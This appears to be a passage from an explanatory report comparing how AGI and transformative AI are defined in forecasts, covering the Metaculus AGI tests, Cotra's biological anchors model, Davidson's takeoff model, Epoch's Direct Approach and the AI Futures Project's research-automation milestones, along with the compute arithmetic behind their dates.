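If $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the dates on which a system could first pass each test, the whole list is satisfied at

$$T=\max(T_1,T_2,T_3,T_4).$$

Passing three of the tests early doesn't bring the resolution date forward, and the chance of passing all four by a given year can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one.

The chance of passing all four tests can be much lower than the chance of passing any one of them. Suppose each test has a 50% chance of being passed by 2030. If the four are independent, the joint chance is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If they are perfectly correlated, because all four depend on the same breakthrough, it is 50%. The actual chance should be somewhere in between, because better general models help with every test but robotics has additional difficulties.

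Someone who answers "2030" after thinking about each test separately can easily forget that the question requires passing all of them. If the four tests are independent, the chance that all have been passed reaches 50% only when the chance for each is about 84%. On a normal curve, that happens about one standard deviation after the median. If each test has a median of 2028 and a standard deviation of three years, the joint median is about 2031.

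The correction is smaller when one test lags well behind the others. With robotic assembly at 50% and the other three tests at 95% each, the chance of passing all four is 43% if the tests are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. The situation in late 2026 looks more like this example, although 95% may be too high for a two-hour Turing test with good judges. Robotic assembly will most likely be the last test passed and so determine the date, and the Turing test is the only other serious candidate.

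Metaculus forecasts fit that judgement only loosely. The nearest question about robots is *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, whose median was 13 August 2030 in a June 2026 copy. The strong AGI median that month was February 2033, two and a half years later, even though a first laboratory demonstration should come before a robot goes on sale. Perhaps forecasters think a model Ferrari is much harder to build than a PC, or expect some other condition to take longer. Only 19 people had forecast the PC question, so the difference may mean nothing. The strong AGI median has since moved to within three months of 13 August 2030.

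It is also possible that many forecasters on the strong AGI question don't think much about robots. None of the eight "key factors" listed on its page in March 2026 concerned robotic assembly. A war over Taiwan had the most votes, as it did on the weak question. At the newest reading, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 26 March 2028 and the upper quartile was October 2036. The lower quartile implies a one-in-four chance that a robot will be able to build the car within about a year and a half of the forecast. That is quick, though not absurd after the results of July and November.

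### Too strict and too lax

Critics say the list is too strict because it includes robotics. An AI system could do most remote jobs, or speed up scientific research, years before any robot can follow the instructions for a model kit. Someone who wants to know when AI will take over office work would get a date that is too late. A rival prediction market, *in what year will we have agi*, treats the Metaculus list as a good start but drops the robotics requirement and calls for the rest to be stronger.

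They also say the list is too lax because it doesn't test long-horizon work or novel research. The exam questions and interview problems take minutes, and the Turing test lasts two hours. A system could pass everything and still be unable to run a project for a month or have an original scientific idea. (Whether passing would change the economy is a separate question.) The two objections are compatible, because the car task is irrelevant to the long-horizon work and research that the list leaves out.

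The Turing test partly answers the second objection. A judge can set any task that fits into two hours of messages, including tasks nobody thought to put on the list, so the judge would soon identify a system trained only for the benchmarks and the car. But failing a task exposes the AI only if the human participants can do it. That rules out most original research, and the two-hour limit rules out a project lasting a month.

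Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not deserve to be called AGI. The market is small, uses play money and depends mostly on its creator's opinion, so this figure is weak evidence. The creator's rough standard is more useful. A system meets it if nothing fundamental would stop it from running a company, developing new medicines or fighting a war, which is far more than any of the four Metaculus tests requires.

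Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, later wrote a Metaculus question that replaces the list with a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. It resolves when a credible document reports that an AI has passed such a test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours, and "informed" means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. Barnett considered this a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than the older one.

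Barnett's rule is clearer about what counts as a pass. At least half the judges have to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans and one AI, that means at least half the judges have to pick a human as most likely to be the AI. If the AI is indistinguishable from a person, each judge has a one in six chance of picking it, so with four independent judges it passes 98% of the time. The rule therefore avoids the oddity of the Loebner criterion, which in effect requires an AI to seem more human than people do.

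Dropping the robot requirement also removes the objection that the criteria are too strict. The objection that they are too lax still partly applies because the test lasts only two hours, although expert judges are much better placed to find tasks that current AI can't do. Barnett's conversation test is harder than the one on the strong list, so the two questions could resolve in either order. The strong AGI question would resolve first only if a robot built the car before an AI could fool the experts.

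## What does "transformative AI" mean in the biological anchors model?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report defines transformative AI (TAI) by its potential effect on the growth of the world economy, not by a list of tests like the ones on Metaculus. The calculation behind the 2050 date includes no growth target. It instead estimates the year in which a developer could afford to train a model roughly as capable as a person working remotely.

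### From the Industrial Revolution to 20–30% growth

Cotra adapted the definition from one that Holden Karnofsky gave in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra later wrote the report. In the rough version, TAI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, in which any one of three things would be enough:

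- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earning more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

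None of these mentions economic growth, and only the one about jobs and wages could be checked without waiting to see how history turned out.

Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than AGI because an AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a similar concern, that older terms such as AGI and "human-level AI" imply the systems most worth worrying about are human-like or very general.

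Most people who encountered the new term "transformative AI" thought it meant a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. Open Philanthropy attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the intended scale, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars did.

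The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is still hard to make precise. By one set of historical estimates, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Someone could argue from those figures that computers have already had as large an impact.

Cotra's version avoids this by using the rate of growth. Gross world product (GWP) grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase in the growth rate. GWP now grows by 2–3% a year, so another tenfold increase would take the rate to 20–30%.

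The bar is so high because Cotra matched the ratio of the growth rates, not the difference between them. Growth rose by only 0.9 percentage points between those two periods, and adding 0.9 points to today's rate would give 3–4%, too small a change to be called a new era. History gives some support for thinking in ratios. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

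According to Cotra's report, the world economy would more than double within four years of TAI's arrival. The arithmetic holds, though only just at the lower end of the range:

$$1.2^4 \approx 2.07, \qquad 1.3^4 \approx 2.86.$$

An economy growing 3% a year expands by less than 13% in four years. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra described the bar as a doubling time that falls from 25 years to two and a half, which is slightly stricter because it requires growth of about 32% a year. In the report, Cotra calls even the 20–30% version a very extreme standard, since most economists consider 6% growth implausible this century.

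### The profitable-use clause

Cotra's definition requires software that would cause a tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was economically profitable. The definition is about what the software could do, so slow adoption doesn't disqualify it.

Suppose a model can do an accountant's work for $5 an hour, and a human accountant costs $40. If firms keep their accountants out of habit, under the clause we ignore the habit and assume they switched. If the model costs $400 an hour, firms wouldn't profit from switching, so its lack of use counts against calling it transformative. Legal bans are harder to classify, because a heavy fine also makes using the model unprofitable. Given the clause's purpose, we should probably ignore bans too, but the wording is unclear.

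TAI can therefore arrive before the growth does. Open Philanthropy similarly says of the Industrial Revolution, the original comparison for TAI, that its eventual impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later.

A Metaculus moderator would have great difficulty resolving a question that used this definition, because nobody can observe what it describes. Statisticians measure the growth that follows from actual adoption, not the growth that would have occurred if the software had been adopted wherever it was profitable. Even if growth rose tenfold, people could disagree about how much of the rise was due to software.

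Later versions of the definition sometimes drop the clause. Davidson, who was Cotra's colleague, restates TAI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year, then investigates whether measured growth will exceed 30% by 2100. Davidson argues that if economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, that would rule out TAI this century. The argument works for the restated definition but not for Cotra's, under which a company could develop TAI in 2050 and governments could restrict it so heavily that growth stayed at 3%.

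Measured growth of 20–30% is therefore a harder condition to meet, because it requires both the software and enough factories, customers and permissions for the software to spread. A forecast of both events should date measured growth later than the software, or at the earliest on the same date.

### Should growth be the test at all?

Cotra told Filan that the definition was meant to isolate what mattered to a philanthropist, which was that AI might upset the world in an extremely good or extremely bad way. Defining TAI by its impact avoided arguments about whether it would be one unified program or many, and whether a machine could have feelings. Cotra acknowledged that this made the definition not very concrete, and said that Open Philanthropy used more specific pictures of TAI when discussing strategy.

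One objection is that AI could change the world radically without speeding up growth. A government might use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent while the economy stagnated. That could meet Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which includes an item on surveillance and weapons, but not a definition based on growth. Cotra concedes in a footnote that AI could be transformative even if growth doesn't change as the definition describes.

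In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek questions what GWP measures. GWP counts final goods, meaning what people consume and what they invest to produce more later. A server farm counts as investment, but most of what an AI system uses up, such as energy and maintenance, counts only as an intermediate input. If AI systems also bid up the price of energy, human GDP could even fall.

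Korinek compares this to two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one sell oil to the AIs on the other and buy remarkable services in return. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services make up only a small part of what the humans consume, so human GDP rises modestly. As a made-up example, if AI services are 5% of consumption and double every year while everything else grows by 2%, total growth is only about 7%. Korinek considered an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy one of the central scenarios.

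The profitable-use clause doesn't solve this problem, because people on the human island may already be using AI wherever it is profitable. Cotra's definition would therefore exclude a world that most people would call transformed. But both objections concern cases that the growth test wrongly excludes. It is much harder to think of software that would cause 20–30% growth and leave the world much as it was, so the test works better as a sufficient condition than as a definition.

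Economists now also use the term without such a threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for 2026 to 2030, and in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. A date for "transformative AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### The event inside the model

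These objections matter less for Cotra's date than one might expect, because the tenfold acceleration is not an input to the model. Lowering the threshold from 20–30% growth to 10% would not change any of the model's parameters. Economic output enters the model only through the cap on spending for a training run, which Cotra sets at 1% of the richest country's GDP. That cap does not affect what the AI must achieve.

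According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Cotra forecasts when a project could obtain enough computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it were running. To estimate how capable the model must be, Cotra pictured a virtual human who could do a remote worker's tasks about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as the worker. Cotra believed that such a model would be transformative if it appeared at the time, but called this level of ability "sufficient if not quite necessary". The real system might have gaps, exceed people in some areas and be somewhat less capable overall.

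Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that people can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. This includes most of a programmer's job and little of a plumber's. The virtual worker wouldn't need to build a model Ferrari, because that is physical work.

*Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes the biological anchors model in plain language and describes its target as an AI model trained to do "the hardest tasks humans can do". Examples include learning science from textbooks as effectively as a person and advancing the field by asking questions, running analyses and writing papers. Research is probably the most important of these tasks. Karnofsky himself focused on AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

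Cotra links this worker to the growth threshold through her judgement that it would produce that much growth. The guide's author suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors even if her definition of TAI had been somewhat different.

### How model size and horizon length set the compute

The growth bar can affect the compute requirement only through judgements about how large the model must be and what kind of training it needs. In the anchors that drive most of the result, the required training compute is

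$$C = F \times H \times K P^{0.8}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is about three or four words. $P$ is the number of parameters, the values that the model learns in training. $K P^{0.8}$ is the number of training samples, where $K$ is a constant. $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per sample.

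**Model size.** Cotra started with the human brain, which a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated to perform around $10^{15}$ operations per second, or roughly one for each synapse. Cotra then adjusted this figure in two ways. A transformative model need not be quite as powerful or versatile as a brain, which might lower it by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (an eye is smaller and takes fewer resources to make than a camera with the same resolution), which might raise it by a factor of a hundred. Together, these adjustments give a model ten times the size of the brain, with $F \approx 10^{16}$.

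The definition affects the forecast's numbers most clearly through the factor of ten that Cotra took off. If the definition had required a complete virtual human, she would not have taken off that factor, and the AI model would have to be ten times larger. Both $F$ and $P$ grow in proportion to the AI model's size, so compute would rise by a factor of $10^{1.8}$, or about 63.

Cotra's assumptions about affordability let us convert that into years. After 2025, spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three. Together these trends increase affordable effective compute by about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so a 63-fold increase in the requirement would delay the date by between four and five years. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) corrects the number of samples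 to grow in direct proportion to $P$ rather than as $P^{0.8}$, which raises the factor from 63 to 100 and would make the delay slightly more than five years.

**Effective horizon length** is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is clear almost immediately, but for a model learning to run a company it might take years, because the consequences of its decisions take that long to appear. Under the definition in Cotra's report, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the horizon also grows when feedback is sparse or misleading, when luck affects the outcome, or when rare situations matter a lot.

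Cotra divided the possibilities into three ranges and gave each a weight.

| Horizon | Range in subjective time | Central compute requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |

The midpoint of the short range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32 seconds. With $F = 10^{16}$, the central figure of $10^{32}$ operations implies about $3 \times 10^{14}$ training samples. The midpoints of the medium and long ranges are about nine hours and a year, so $H$ grows by a factor of about a thousand from each range to the next. The central compute figures grow by a factor of only about 300, presumably because Cotra adjusted each distribution in light of existing machine learning systems.

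Going from the short to the long horizon adds five orders of magnitude, which would take about thirteen years at the same pace. It would take longer in practice, because Cotra expected the gains from prices and spending to run out eventually.

The growth threshold affects the horizon length by determining which tasks the model has to learn. A modeller could give the long-horizon range almost no weight if TAI only had to answer customer complaints, but that range is harder to dismiss if TAI has to do original research.

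Even then, the definition doesn't determine the training horizon, because a long task doesn't always need long-horizon training. In Karnofsky's example, a model could practise writing a good next sentence a million times, then produce a whole essay by repeating that step. If research breaks down in the same way, a short horizon might be enough. If it doesn't, the compute requirement could be a hundred thousand times larger for the same TAI and the same growth, so disagreement about the horizon is disagreement about how machines learn.

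Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the "seconds" horizon is now ruled out, because AI systems already do tasks that take people hours and have not become AGI. But that evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which measure what finished models can do, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. The AI Futures Project's rough guess is that about 90% of AI training around the time of its post was next-word prediction. If models trained mainly on such short tasks can now do hours of work, that seems to favour short training horizons. However, developers have more recently begun training models on complete tasks as well, so the evidence is not decisive either way.

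The rest of the weight depends even less on the growth bar. Cotra gave 10% to an anchor based on the human genome, which assumes a long horizon and centres on $10^{33}$ operations. She gave another 10% to the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations, and 5% to the computation one human brain performs while growing up, about $10^{28}$ operations after adjustment. Neither of these last two anchors uses a horizon length. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, which makes a factor of 63 for the definition small by comparison.

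### When the two events come apart

Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as software that could speed up growth tenfold, but the model estimates when one particular route to that software becomes affordable. Rose Hadshar, in a summary for the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore describes the output as the probability that the compute required for TAI would be attainable in a given year. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

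Transformative AI (TAI) could arrive before anyone can afford to train a single model that would transform the economy alone, because several specialised models, perhaps combined with hand-written software, might do so together. Training one huge model is an unusually brute-force approach, so Epoch AI's guide treats the date when it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound" on the date of TAI.

The calculated event could also come before transformative AI, because developers who can afford the compute may not have deployed a system yet and might still lack the data or training environments they need. Cotra expected this proxy to introduce considerable error, but less than the uncertainty already in the model.

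Changing the growth figure therefore doesn't convert the forecast to another definition. A less demanding definition, such as the somewhat weaker one Cotra had adopted by 2022, brings the date forward only if the modeller also decides that a smaller model or a shorter horizon would be enough to meet it.

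## What events do later compute-based models date?

By 2022 Cotra had decided that a smaller model would be enough for transformative AI, and that it could learn from shorter tasks. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040. Later compute-based models date different events, from AI that can do a fifth of the world's mental work to AI that can replace a company's researchers. None of them requires a physical task like assembling the model car in the Metaculus question.

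### Cotra's lower bar

In 2020, Cotra expected a virtual remote worker to transform the world mainly by speeding up science. By 2022, she thought AI could start the same process with a narrower skill. If it automated most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering, AI progress would become many times faster, and developers would soon have systems that could do the rest of science.

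The argument depends on how short the wait for an AI scientist would be. Suppose human developers would need ten years to build one. If AI developers made the field move ten times faster from the start of that period, it would take only one year. The world would change almost as soon as if the AI scientist already existed, so Cotra counted the AI developers as transformative.

This lowers the compute requirement in two ways. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the model can be smaller. The effective horizon can also be shorter, because the first transformative models no longer have to be good at learning unfamiliar skills. The need for that ability was Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons in 2020, and it raised her median horizon to several subjective hours. To acquire it, a model might have to practise mastering new subjects from scratch, with each attempt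 taking about as long as a person would need.

An AI that only has to speed up AI research can train on the kind of work it will do. Cotra listed public code, companies' private code and recordings of programmers' keystrokes as possible training data. Code shows most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work. Cotra had changed her mind about whether transformative AI needed to learn how to learn, but had seen little evidence since 2020 that this took less compute than she had thought. This part of her update is therefore a change of definition.

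Some readers of the update doubted the tenfold speed-up, because research needs computing time for experiments as well as labour. Suppose experiments account for half of the ten years. AI developers who work ten times faster would cut the other five years to six months, so the AI scientist would arrive after five and a half years instead of one. Automating AI research and automating science would then be clearly separate events.

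Cotra listed reasons for the earlier date in rough order of importance, with the lower bar first, but did not separate out how much of the change it explained. The list also included continued progress in deep learning, faster growth in research spending, and a correction to the price of computing. Some other considerations pushed the date later.

The ten-year shift also makes Cotra's change of view look larger than it was. Her probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose only from 50% to about 60%, though her probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%.

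A system that met the 2022 bar would very likely solve the interview problems on the strong Metaculus list. It might still fail either Turing test, since research ability doesn't require a convincing human persona. It could also meet the 2022 bar without being able to control a robot.

### What a lower bar is worth in years

Suppose a lower bar reduces the compute requirement by $D$ orders of magnitude, and the effective compute that developers can afford grows by $g$ orders of magnitude a year. The date then moves earlier by $D/g$ years. If chips and algorithms each double in efficiency every 2.5 years and spending stays constant,

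$$g = 2 \times \frac{\log_{10} 2}{2.5} \approx 0.24.$$

One order of magnitude then corresponds to about 4.2 years, and three correspond to about 12.5. A modeller who moved from the middle of Cotra's medium horizon range to the middle of the short one would subtract roughly three orders of magnitude.

| What grows | Orders of magnitude a year | Years per order of magnitude | Years for three |
|---|---|---|---|
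| Chips and algorithms, each doubling every 2.5 years | 0.24 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| The same, with spending doubling every two years | 0.39 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Algorithms only, threefold a year | 0.48 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms only, sixfold a year | 0.78 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Algorithms sixfold a year, chips doubling every 2.5 years | 0.90 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The row with growing spending is closest to what Cotra assumed in 2020 for the years after 2025. The threefold figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on biological anchors, which found that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, not the 30% Cotra assumed (quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The sixfold figure is an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025).

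These estimates differ by a factor of two, and neither measures progress towards a system that nobody has built. The main study that Cotra relied on in 2020 found that efficiency at recognising images doubled every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do.

Even so, a change of definition moves the date much less when progress is faster. The same cut of three orders of magnitude moves the date by 12.5 years at the slowest pace in the table, but by under four years if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

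The conversion also gives a rough check on the 2022 update. Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. With spending doubling every two years, correcting this moves the date about two and a half years earlier, regardless of the definition. Moving all the weight from the medium to the short horizon would move the date 7.7 years earlier, but Cotra already had some weight on the short horizon and did not move all the rest there. A smaller model would add to the effect. The less demanding definition could therefore account for most of the remaining shift or for only a few years of it.

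### A share of cognitive work

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates training compute with the method from biological anchors, but focuses on two milestones. The first is AI that can "readily" do 20% of cognitive tasks. The second is AI that can do all of them, which Davidson calls AGI.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding, second by second, what to do with the wrench, but not physically turning it.

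Davidson weights each task by the total people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of debugging by someone paid $80 an hour counts four times as much as an hour by someone paid $20. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the software and the workflow would be profitable and an organisation that made this a priority could finish within a year.

The model also distinguishes between performing a task and fully automating it. If people write a billion emails a day and there are only enough chips for AI to write a million, AI can perform the task but can't yet fully automate it. Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could fully automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could fully automate 100%. This measures capability, because it doesn't require anyone to have adopted the AI. Davidson tracks economic impact separately, by how long GDP growth takes to rise from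 5% to 20% a year.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the model dated AGI to 2040 with Davidson's settings. GATE, a later Epoch AI model that estimates the training requirement in the same way, gives 2034.

The time between the two milestones again depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do a fifth of them. At 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, the second milestone would come almost 17 years after the first. But Davidson gave even odds that the interval would be under three years, which would require effective compute to grow about twentyfold a year. Growth could be that fast because investment should rise sharply once AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, and AI would be doing some of the research.

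An AI that did only 20% of cognitive tasks could pass very little of the strong Metaculus list, since it might reach that share through programming and bookkeeping alone. AI that did 100% should pass the exam questions, the programming problems and the two-hour conversation. It should also be able to work out how to build the model Ferrari, because seeing the parts and choosing each movement are cognitive tasks. The Metaculus question supposes that the system has suitable robot hardware, so the only remaining delay would be the wait for good enough robot hands. Even then, the AI might not qualify, because Metaculus requires a unified system and Davidson's AGI can be a collection of separate ones.

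### Writing that passes for a person's

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, dates an event much closer to a Turing test. The event is the arrival of a model that can match human performance on a task whose automation would be transformative, such as writing scientific papers. Barnett also wrote the stricter conversation question on Metaculus. The method estimates the compute required without using the brain as a reference.

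"The Direct Approach" starts from a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human text, averaged over tokens (words or parts of words). Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people are unpredictable. The excess above that minimum measures how far the model's writing differs from people's. It also equals the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the two apart. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 99 to 1 needs $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token, that takes about 460 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

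If the judge can't tell the model's text from a person's over the length of a whole paper, the model can write papers about as well as people do. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, give the compute needed to reduce the excess loss to that level. Barnett and Besiroglu also allowed for human judges being much less perceptive than an ideal one. They treated the result as an upper bound on the compute needed, since there may be ways to do science that take less compute than imitating scientists perfectly.

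The answer is extremely sensitive to the length of the task. Under the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the excess loss falls in proportion to about $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is training compute. Text that has to pass for ten times as long needs a tenth of the excess, and so

$$10^{1/0.154} \approx 10^{6.5}$$

times more compute. In biological anchors, a tenfold longer horizon costs only one order of magnitude. At 0.24 orders of magnitude a year, 6.5 of them are worth 27 years, and at the sixfold pace they are still worth more than eight. A dispute about whether a transformative task is as long as an abstract or as long as a paper can therefore outweigh almost everything else in this model. In early 2024, Epoch AI's default settings gave a median of 2033.

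The Metaculus tests are harder than the Direct Approach's standard in one way, because the judge asks the questions. The Direct Approach's ideal judge only reads typical text, while a Turing test judge can steer towards the rare subjects on which the model is least humanlike. The tests are easier in another way, because the text is shorter and need not contain a scientific result. Someone typing for two hours might produce 2,000 words, fewer than most scientific papers contain.

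### From automated coding to all expert work

The AI Futures Model has several milestones instead of one. The AI Futures Project defines them in terms of people whom AI could replace or surpass:

- An **Automated Coder** can do all the coding at an AI company.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It can automate AI research completely.
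- A **Superintelligent AI Researcher** is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the distance between that person and the median researcher.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An **artificial superintelligence** is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the distance between them and the median professional.

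The model simulates AI research and uses the simulation to date the coding and research milestones. Its dates for the two broadest milestones are less well supported because they depend on a very rough conversion of research ability into general ability. In the AI Futures Project's forecast plots, "AGI" means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is much more demanding than passing the strong Metaculus list.

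The exact wording of these milestones can matter too. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues required only that a Superhuman AI Researcher be preferable to the best human researchers working without AI. Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, now counts AI research as almost fully automated if the leading company's rate of progress would fall by less than 25% after it dismissed all its technical staff.

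An AI system could pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the best human team without AI progresses at a speed of 1, the AI alone at 1.2, and the company's current mix of people and AI at 2. The company would choose the AI over the human team, so it passes the first test. But dismissing the staff would slow progress by 40%, so it fails the second. The December 2025 definition, under which human researchers are obsolete, is closer to Cotra's test.

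Raising or lowering the bar has little effect on the date in the newest version of the model. Lifland and colleagues give a simple calculation for the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

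$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date of May 2028. The full model implies a speed-up of 32 instead of 20. With that figure the wait is about 25 months, so a bar 60% higher delays the date by less than four months.

In the older method, which is based on the length of coding tasks, changing the requirement also moves the date only a little. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from 80% success on tasks that take a person three years to 80% success on tasks that take one year. The AI Futures Project reports that he estimates task length doubles every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

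The forecasters' other disagreements are large by these standards. After their own adjustments in August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not been clear about whether it was predicting what would happen or how soon it could happen. The Metaculus questions have no such condition, and forecasters there have to allow for a pause or new regulation. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give different dates for the same capability.

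In the November update, Lifland and colleagues also estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by extrapolating an Anthropic graph of the share of its research tasks that AI had automated, and to what degree. This gave late 2027. A simple model by Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration. That would also put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

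All of this evidence concerns AI research, and there is a dispute about how far it applies to the broader milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with later dates often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but expect a delay afterwards because AI would still need data from other fields. The METR report on Anthropic contains no evidence on that step. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build its successors, and sometimes uses "superintelligence" for either milestone. Tadepalli seems right that AI would still need this data, since faster AI research does not by itself produce records of how to run a hospital. But if Mowshowitz is right about the speed, the delay may be short, in which case the two definitions will again give similar dates.

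Neither the Automated Coder nor the Superhuman AI Researcher has to pass a Turing test or control a robot, so both could arrive while the strong Metaculus question is unresolved. Conversely, a system could solve interview problems, imitate a person for two hours and assemble a model car without being able to maintain a large codebase.

A Top-Expert-Dominating AI should be able to pass everything on the strong list except perhaps the car, because it is unclear whether "virtually all cognitive tasks" covers the second-by-second control of hands that Davidson includes. Planned Obsolescence also has a milestone far beyond the car. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if the AI population and the physical infrastructure it runs on could survive and keep growing after all humans had died. The AI would have to repair that infrastructure itself.

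### The events side by side

In the table, "implied" means that a system meeting the definition should be able to do the thing, although nobody has to test it.

| Event | Physical work | Economic change | Conversation test | Automating research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI question | No | No | Yes, Loebner type | No |
| Strong AGI question | Yes, assembling a model car | No | Yes, two hours with images and audio | No |
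| Transformative AI, Cotra's 2020 definition | No | Potential for tenfold faster growth if used wherever profitable | No | Not required, but the expected route |
| Transformative AI, Cotra's 2022 bar | No | Expected to follow | No | Yes, most machine-learning research |
| 20% of cognitive tasks, Davidson | No | Use must be profitable, but need not happen | No | Not necessarily |
| 100% of cognitive tasks, Davidson | Only the mental part | Use must be profitable, but need not happen | Implied | Yes |
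| Direct Approach | No | Expected to follow | Similar, but the judge only reads | Yes, if the chosen task is research |
| Automated Coder | No | No | No | Only the coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | No | No | Yes, all AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No | No | Implied | Yes, in virtually all fields |
| Self-sufficient AI, Cotra | Yes, maintaining its own infrastructure | An industrial base that runs without people | No | Not by definition |

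## Would passing the AGI tests bring transformative growth?

A system could pass every test on the strong Metaculus list and leave world growth at 3% a year, and different software could speed up growth tenfold without being able to build a model car. Turning a date for AGI into a date for transformative AI (TAI) therefore requires knowing how likely growth is to follow, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance that human-level AI would lead to a year of at least 30% growth. Economists in a survey that ended in February 2026 expected the US economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year, even when told to assume AI that surpassed people at most tasks.

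### What each definition leaves out

The Metaculus tests put no limit on cost. A system that passed all four would resolve the question even if it cost $5,000 an hour to run, but at that price it would not be transformative under Cotra's profitable-use clause. Passing the car test also would not mean that a robot was worth buying, because one good build in a hundred attempts is enough to pass.

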